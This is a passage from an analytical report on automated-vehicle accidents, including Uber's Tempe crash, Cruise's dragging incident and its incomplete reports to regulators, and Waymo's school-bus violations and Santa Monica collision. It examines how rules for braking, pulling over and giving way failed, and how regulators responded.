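On 26 November, a committee appointed by the village presented a draft report that gave a much broader explanation than the earlier one. The committee criticised poor risk assessment, too little training in manual intervention and a vague division of roles between the village and its contractor. It also found that the village had put showing results ahead of safety, and noted two earlier accidents that had damaged only property. This criticism is more credible because a committee chosen by the village had reason to be lenient. The draft is due to go to the village assembly on 8 December, and the village has not decided whether to resume the service.

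The operator was driving, so is responsible for how the shuttle moved. But the village chose a service that depended on frequent manual driving, and the village and its contractor could have made sure that operators were able to do it safely. Blaming the operator alone would leave the next one with the same task and lack of training. The designers of the automated system also share some responsibility if they knew how often it would stop for people it could not pass.

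Japan had no obvious national body to resolve this. Yoshihiro Suda, the engineer who chairs the country's investigation committee for automated-vehicle accidents, explained in *原因究明と再発防止のための事故調査及び情報共有について* (2024) that the committee covers, in principle, vehicles at Level 3 and above. It would not normally cover a Level 2 shuttle like Yahiko's, even though shuttles at that level depend most on handovers between the automated system and a human driver.

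On 27 February 2026, a Level 2 shuttle bus run by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government hit the kerb of a central reservation with two passengers on board. The authority could not say whether the bus had been in automated or manual mode, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*. A reliable record of each change of control would have shown which. The authority put ordinary buses on the route and postponed another trial that used the same type of system.

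In April 2025, the driver of an autonomous bus in Osaka switched to manual control after an error message, let two passengers off and then left the seat to fetch a phone and look up the manual. The bus rolled down a gentle slope into a concrete wall, according to The Machine Record's *An Osaka Metro autonomous EV bus rolled into a concrete wall*. Osaka Metro, the operator, investigated both the driver's actions and a possible mechanical fault. Japan's transport ministry also lists mistakes in switching between automatic and manual driving as a cause of damage in trials, and attributes these mistakes to inattention and too much trust in the system.

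### Where buses run without a driver

Many buses that operators call self-driving still have someone on board who can take over. The automated bus that circled the castle in Hikone, near Kyoto, in October and November 2026 ran at Level 2, with a driver and a top speed below 18 km/h (Otsu, 2026, *滋賀・彦根城周辺で無料自動運転バス 11月15日まで、1日8便*). The trial was partly meant to test how the bus coped with parked vehicles. In Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, regular automated service on a university loop was due to start on 2 October (クラウド Watch, 2026, *「筑波大学循環」で自動運転バスの本格運行が10月2日スタート*), but it is unclear whether those buses carry a driver.

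Earlier in 2026, Norwegian authorities approved the e-ATAK, the model involved in the Gothenburg collision, to operate without a safety driver, according to Sustainable Bus. The model had entered service in the Norwegian city of Stavanger in 2022. The approval alone doesn't show how many passengers now travel without a safety driver. Elsewhere in Europe, operators still rely largely on local permits for particular cities and routes.

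Japan's pioneering driverless service began carrying passengers in the town of Eiheiji in May 2023, using a vehicle that resembled an electric golf cart and travelled at no more than 12 km/h. The town suspended the service that October after the vehicle hit a parked bicycle, as NDTV's *Japan's First Fully Self-Driving Vehicle Project Suspended After Accident* reported. None of the four passengers was hurt. The service later returned but stopped again on 31 March 2026, according to Momota (2026) in *まさかの休止！運転手のいない｢自動運転レベル4｣先駆的だった永平寺町の事業が休止を決断したワケ*.

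The Japanese government is nevertheless preparing for buses without a driver's seat. On 19 November 2026, the transport ministry published draft safety standards for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h unless the automated system is driving, and invited comments until 19 December, according to 日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (2026). A person could still steer such a bus past pedestrians it had stopped for, but only at about walking pace.

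## False alarms and fallback manoeuvres: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Unlike the buses that stopped whenever they were in doubt, Uber's test cars waited a second before braking hard, to avoid needless stops. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath to clear the lane. Both companies had treated their rules for delaying braking and clearing the lane as ordinary engineering.

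### Tempe: an object that kept changing

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

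The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The category usually supplied a likely goal, such as following a lane, which the software combined with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were.

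| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
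| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road throughout, but the software kept discarding the earlier positions that would have shown this. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for that to work.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted that she would cross even if it had. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured movement, which required the category to stay the same. Yet Uber trained its human operators to expect people to cross anywhere, and operators told investigators that this happened routinely. The prediction software therefore gave less protection to people who broke crossing rules, even if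 nobody at Uber decided that they deserved less.

### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began.

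Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

If the danger remained after one second, the car would brake firmly only if it could still avoid the collision without exceeding Uber's two limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

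Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. When the one-second delay began, the car already could not avoid her within its limits, so without the delay it would have sounded the alarm earlier but still slowed gently. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her at that moment. If it had braked as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. If its braking had also been able to build up at 20 m/s³, the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

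The delay also began just when the car needed to brake hard, and at 43 mph a car covers 19 metres in a second. Earlier braking could have been much gentler. 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. That rate is only slightly above the EU's usual limit for automated vehicles with standing passengers. But the software had no rule for slowing down as a precaution when its classification of an object kept changing.

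The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable.

### The car's own brakes and the person at the wheel

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no built-in priority for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

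Volvo, the car's manufacturer, ran the simulation and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got broadly similar results on a test track, where the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation, braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference therefore came from how each system responded once it had detected the danger.

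Uber relied on the operator to intervene. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as it improves. But about five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars so that it could run more of them. It seldom checked the video from the cameras facing its operators, although such checks had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment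 and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation. She was clearly at fault, but she had no say in the braking rules or in Uber's decision to have her work alone in the car.

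### San Francisco: clearing the lane

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The car carried her on its bonnet and roof before she fell into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent.

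The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with the two colliding. But its planner checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not where a collision might throw her. She landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking by then to avoid her. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

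According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's software responded to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it over. The response depended on who or what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved, and how severe the collision seemed.

Pulling over is usually sensible. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, and it can block an ambulance. A minimal risk condition therefore depends on where the vehicle stops as well as on whether it is stationary, and Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reach a place away from moving traffic. In San Francisco the sequence went wrong in several steps:

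1. Just before impact, the car's lidar could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.
2. It rated a side collision as less serious than a frontal one, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
3. The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting her, then began moving again in less than a tenth of a second.
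4. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept this as a place to stop.
5. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.
6. It stopped when the software detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and treated this as a fault.

The software did not require the car to stay still after a collision until it had established that nobody was underneath. Cruise had already taken a similar precaution by making the software treat any unidentified object as a pedestrian when choosing its response, so changes in how it classified the woman did not affect the decision to pull over. Cruise had no equivalent precaution for uncertainty about where she was, even though one of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

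Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. One of Cruise's remote staff later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, according to an internal interviewer's notes, but the car paused too briefly for anyone to intervene. The car could have waited for a person's approval before moving, though this would have blocked the lane for longer.

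Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles, which was probably too few to expose the problem. At the estimated rate, 100 million miles of driving would lead to between one and ten such collisions.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and then California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer questions. Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems had probably prevented both agencies from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's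 transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left much of this work to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report. In the second report, a week later, Cruise said it had nothing to update. It included the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to. Cruise also showed journalists a video that ended before its car hit the woman, and kept showing it after managers knew what happened next.

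These omissions mattered because the first impact was probably unavoidable, but a different rule could have prevented the dragging. A regulator who did not know about the dragging had little reason to ask what the car does after a collision.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but the Department of Motor Vehicles waited ten days for its copy, and there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the department had not noticed the dragging. The investigators interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that GM was also a client of the law firm, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

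The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise offered $75,000 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports it had submitted.

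Two months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission undermines Quinn Emanuel's more generous reading. The three payments totalled about $2.1 million and hurt the company far less than losing its permit did.

### Weighing false alarms, and finding the exception

Uber's problem was a trade between false alarms and missed dangers. If p is the probability that a danger is real, braking reduces expected harm when:

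p × harm that braking would prevent > (1 − p) × harm that needless braking would cause

Another second of data can improve the estimate of p, but braking can prevent less harm as the car gets closer. Uber fixed the wait at one second regardless of distance. Its system also did not brake hard when it could not avoid a collision entirely, which in effect counted the benefit of a slower impact as zero. Transport for London instead limits how often false positives can occur, which lets a bus brake at once when the danger is real.

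Cruise failed in a different way. Its rule for pulling over made sense after many collisions, because moving the car reduced the danger from other traffic. In San Francisco, moving the car was the greatest danger, but the rule still applied. Adding one exception does not solve the general problem, because engineers have to foresee each situation in which the reason for the rule fails. They can find these situations more easily by writing down why a rule exists and then looking for cases in which following it would have the opposite effect.

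Under the exception, a car that stays still whenever someone might be underneath it will sometimes block a road because of a plastic bag. Blocking a road briefly is usually better than risking a second injury, so the car should move only when there is strong evidence that the space is clear.

Cruise also had trouble with false alarms. In August 2024 it recalled software in 1,194 vehicles (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, the cars could brake unexpectedly when another road user followed closely, which increased the risk of a rear-end collision.

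### What changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for too long. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

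Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined its cars to a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the new rules would have worked as well on the road in Tempe. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company.

Cruise changed its collision software and said that, with the change, the car in San Francisco would have stayed still. It installed the update on cars with human supervisors and promised to install it on its driverless fleet before restarting service. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

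After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety reports before testing on public roads, and asked Arizona to approve each company's plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators. In 2021 NHTSA made crash reports compulsory, and Cruise later filed its incomplete accounts under this system. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. The UN rules approved in June 2026 go further by requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks, which Uber lacked in 2018.

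## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Cruise's car dragged a woman along the road because it applied a sensible rule about clearing the lane in the wrong situation. In 2025, a similar Waymo rule about keeping out of the way of buses led its driverless taxis to drive past school buses that had stopped for children.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the driver's side. Drivers must stop for these signals and stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA rated the likelihood of earlier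 similar incidents as high, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### Two rules in conflict

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because of a fault described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed not to impede "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could therefore drive on if its software concluded that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle.

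The two rules can be written like this:

- Wait: if B, stay still.
- Clear: if I, move.

The letter B means that a school bus ahead has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The letter I means that the software classifies the car as impeding a priority vehicle.

| B: bus signals active | I: car classed as impeding | If Clear ranks first | If Wait ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Drive normally | Drive normally |
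| No | Yes | Move | Move |
| Yes | No | Stay still | Stay still |
| Yes | Yes | **Move** | **Stay still** |

The order of priority matters only in the last row. According to Waymo, the feature for clearing the way had existed for some time, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The software then began to class cars waiting for school buses as impeding a priority vehicle, so the situation in the last row began to occur on real streets.

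Waymo did not say in its filing whether the software used a strict ranking or weighed the two aims against each other. Weights could have produced the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner assigns a penalty of 10 points for passing an active school bus and 12 for impeding a priority vehicle, each multiplied by its probability. The planner is 95% sure that the bus's signals are active, so the penalty for moving is 9.5. If it estimates a 50% chance that the car is impeding the bus, the penalty for staying is 6 and the car waits. If a new prediction model raises that estimate to 90%, the penalty for staying becomes 10.8 and the car drives past the bus, even though the value placed on the children's safety has not changed.

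Waymo's update put waiting first. A car that always waits for a school bus could block a fire engine behind it, but this is usually acceptable because the bus driver can keep the children back and fold in the stop arm to let the traffic through. The order of the rules helps only when the software recognises that the bus's signals are active. If it doesn't, as in the first two rows of the table, the car may drive on regardless of which rule ranks first.

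In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggests that Waymo has been moving from separate modules with explicit rules towards end-to-end learning, and that the incidents look like the result of such a change. The filing supports only the narrower claim that a change to the prediction component exposed a bad interaction with another component.

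### Austin's cameras

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October 2025 while investigating a rise in incidents involving stopped school buses. The company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, listed more violations. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that they recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025. If each of these led to a citation, the recalled fault explains at most 12 of them. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, which was three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

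The recall covered a fault in which cars that had stopped, or were stopping, set off too early. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director, said some cars did not stop at all before approaching the bus. So Waymo's cars probably had more than one problem with school buses.

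On 20 November, the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). One video showed a car driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In the letter, the lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

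The letter also argued that the update was "clearly not working", because five violations had followed Waymo's assurance of 5 November. This conclusion was premature, because Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November. All 19 violations had happened by the 14th, so the cars involved in those five may have been running the old software. Better evidence came on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

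In an email on 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop operating during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the suspension. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

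Cummings thought a suspension would be easy because it would take only about 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon, but the district had asked for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. As a compromise, Waymo could have kept its cars off particular streets for a few minutes around each scheduled stop, since school buses run on fixed routes at known times. Companies already adjust their cars' operating conditions in this way for rain and fog.

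In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed the test. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

One of these shows how a car that had correctly stopped could still pass the bus. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students from the other side of a road with two through lanes in each direction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based on video:

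1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
2. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car overtook the waiting Waymo car and passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

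Nobody was hurt. Human drivers were responsible for five of the six illegal passes, and none of those five vehicles had been the first to stop.

The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had trouble deciding whether the signals were active. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding in its headline, since the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The agent answered wrongly, but Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

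How much should a "No" count? Suppose that the car's own sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time (both figures are invented). After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

The stronger the car's own evidence, the less a single "No" should change its behaviour. Asking a second agent would reduce the figure to about 0.4% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but they might not be, because both would see the same unclear video. Waiting is safer still, because a wrong "No" sent the car past children, and a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car until the bus moved off.

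Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the criteria by which a car or a remote assistant could decide to pass a stopped school bus. It is unclear what Waymo replied. The company later worked with the Austin district to collect data on different bus light patterns, which suggests that its cars had trouble recognising some of them.

### The query of November 2026

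On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. These are almost three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents". Most of the incidents identified in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

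The update may still have made a difference. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period after the update lasted almost a year, so most of the incidents could have come later even if the weekly rate had fallen by half. In Austin, the rate fell from about 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November to about 0.6 a week over the next two months, although school holidays account for part of the drop.

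The public seems to have heard about only some of the later incidents. Because most of the incidents came later, NHTSA must know of at least 20 later ones if it counted all 19 of Austin's early violations. Austin had reported only five later ones by mid-January.

Waymo told reporters that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The absence of citations would be real evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has a camera, though the period includes the summer holidays. It is much weaker evidence in cities where a police officer would have to see a violation to issue a citation. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed Waymo's claims.

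### A low injury rate and a repeated violation

Waymo's broader defence is its safety record. The company says its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians is one-twelfth that of human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). None of the school-bus violations in its recall filing led to a collision, and the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses.

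Human drivers pass stopped school buses illegally very often. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or roughly 3,500 in the five months in which Waymo's cars committed 24. Waymo's share was about 0.7%. If its cars made up less than that share of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, they did worse than the average driver. The comparison means little without the number of such encounters, which NHTSA asked Waymo to provide.

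The average driver is also a low benchmark. Britain's law and the new UN rules compare self-driving vehicles with a competent and careful driver, who does not pass stopped school buses.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence too. After 24 passes without one, the chance of hitting somebody could still be as high as 12% per pass, at a 95% confidence level. The actual risk is probably far lower. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths nationwide between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, according to The Verge, and Austin's drivers alone pass buses thousands of times a year. But those figures describe human drivers, and Waymo's cars might be more or less dangerous when they pass a bus.

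A low average injury rate gives Waymo a good argument against suspending its service during school hours, because more pedestrians might be hurt if its customers travelled with human drivers instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Waymo's cars in Austin drive a million miles in those hours over ten weeks, and that human drivers would injure one pedestrian over the same distance. If Waymo's cars injure pedestrians at one-twelfth of that rate, keeping the service running would prevent about 0.92 injuries. At 1.5 violations a week, the cars would also pass 15 school buses. Suspending the service would prevent more injuries than it caused only if more than 6% of those passes hurt a child.

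But Waymo could have kept its service running and had its cars wait for school buses. A car that waits loses less than a minute and keeps nearly all the benefit of being safer elsewhere. The pedestrian record compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, but the school-bus fault should be judged by comparing cars that have the fault with the same cars without it. By that comparison, passing the bus has almost no benefit for anyone except the car's passengers, and the car on 12 January carried no passengers.

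The rule also protects children in a way that injury rates don't measure. A seven-year-old can't reliably judge whether an approaching car will stop. The stop arm is meant to make that judgement unnecessary, so it works only if drivers almost always obey it. An illegal pass makes the signal less reliable even if it hurts nobody, and other people have to compensate. Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo car near a stop.

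Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to Waymo taking risks on other people's behalf. The Verge quotes him as writing, "They say they like the odds, but it is not their gamble to make." The objection loses some force because children who ride school buses also walk beside ordinary roads, where they may be safer with Waymo's cars around, just as London's bus passengers benefit from emergency braking when they get off and walk. It is still strong in this case because Waymo could have removed the extra risk without giving up that benefit.

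A temporary restriction at school time is more reasonable for Waymo's fleet than for Austin's human drivers, who are not barred from the roads at those hours despite their thousands of violations. The human drivers' violations are spread among thousands of people, and Hafezizadeh credits the cameras with reducing repeat offences. Waymo's cars share their software, so one fault can recur across the city until the company corrects it. At $300 each, tickets for all 24 of Waymo's violations would have cost $7,200, which is too little to deter a company of its size. A shared fault is also easier to correct, since one update can reach every car in under two weeks, and the restriction can end as soon as the update has been shown to work.

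### Santa Monica: a child between two cars

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB began its investigation in Austin, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. It braked but hit her with the area near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

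The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane until a remote assistant, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb. Cruise's car had started moving again before anyone could intervene.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the robotaxi hit the girl at under 6 mph. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

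The comparison is useful, but it covers only what happens once the child appears. It gives the human driver the same position and, apparently, the same speed as the Waymo car, so it measures how quickly each would brake but doesn't show whether either should have been going more slowly. A rough calculation can separate the effect of braking from that of starting speed. With steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount. This was 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human driver. Subtracting these amounts from the squares of other starting speeds, then taking square roots, gives the last three rows below.

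| Driver | Speed before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human driver in Waymo's model | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| The same human driver at the speed limit | 25 mph | 23 mph |
| The same human driver, much slower | 10 mph | 3 mph |
| Waymo's car, slightly slower | 15 mph | No collision |

The calculation leaves out the distance covered before braking starts. Including it would make the collision at 25 mph worse and might prevent the one at 10 mph.

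William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. The third row supports him. The last row is less favourable to Waymo, because its car would have stopped in time if it had been going only 2 mph slower.

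A careful driver would have had many reasons to slow down. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious in these conditions. Koopman also argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once one considers how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the surroundings.

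The girl was also only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been breaking that limit moments before. The published facts don't establish this, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have accelerated gently, at about 1 m/s², and reached 17 mph before it braked. But a driver who was watching the queue would have had little reason to speed up there.

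In June 2026, Waymo introduced a new model of a "careful, competent" driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the new model, unlike the older one, can reproduce how a person drives leading up to a crash. It is unclear what result the new model would give for Santa Monica. A fair test would let the modelled driver choose a speed when turning into the street, with the school behind and the queue of cars in view.

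The car in Santa Monica was within the 25 mph limit, and as far as is known it broke no traffic rule at the moment of the crash. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 would have added only 3.5 seconds over 200 metres. In Austin, Waymo's cars broke a clear rule but hurt nobody. A regulator would have had to look at both injuries and violations to catch both problems.

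## Who sets the rule: owners, makers or the law

Waymo decided how fast its car should drive near the school in Santa Monica. A customer could not have asked for 15 mph, and the parents at the kerb had no say. The owner of a private car could also make such choices, or the law could make them for everybody.

### Approving of a car and buying it

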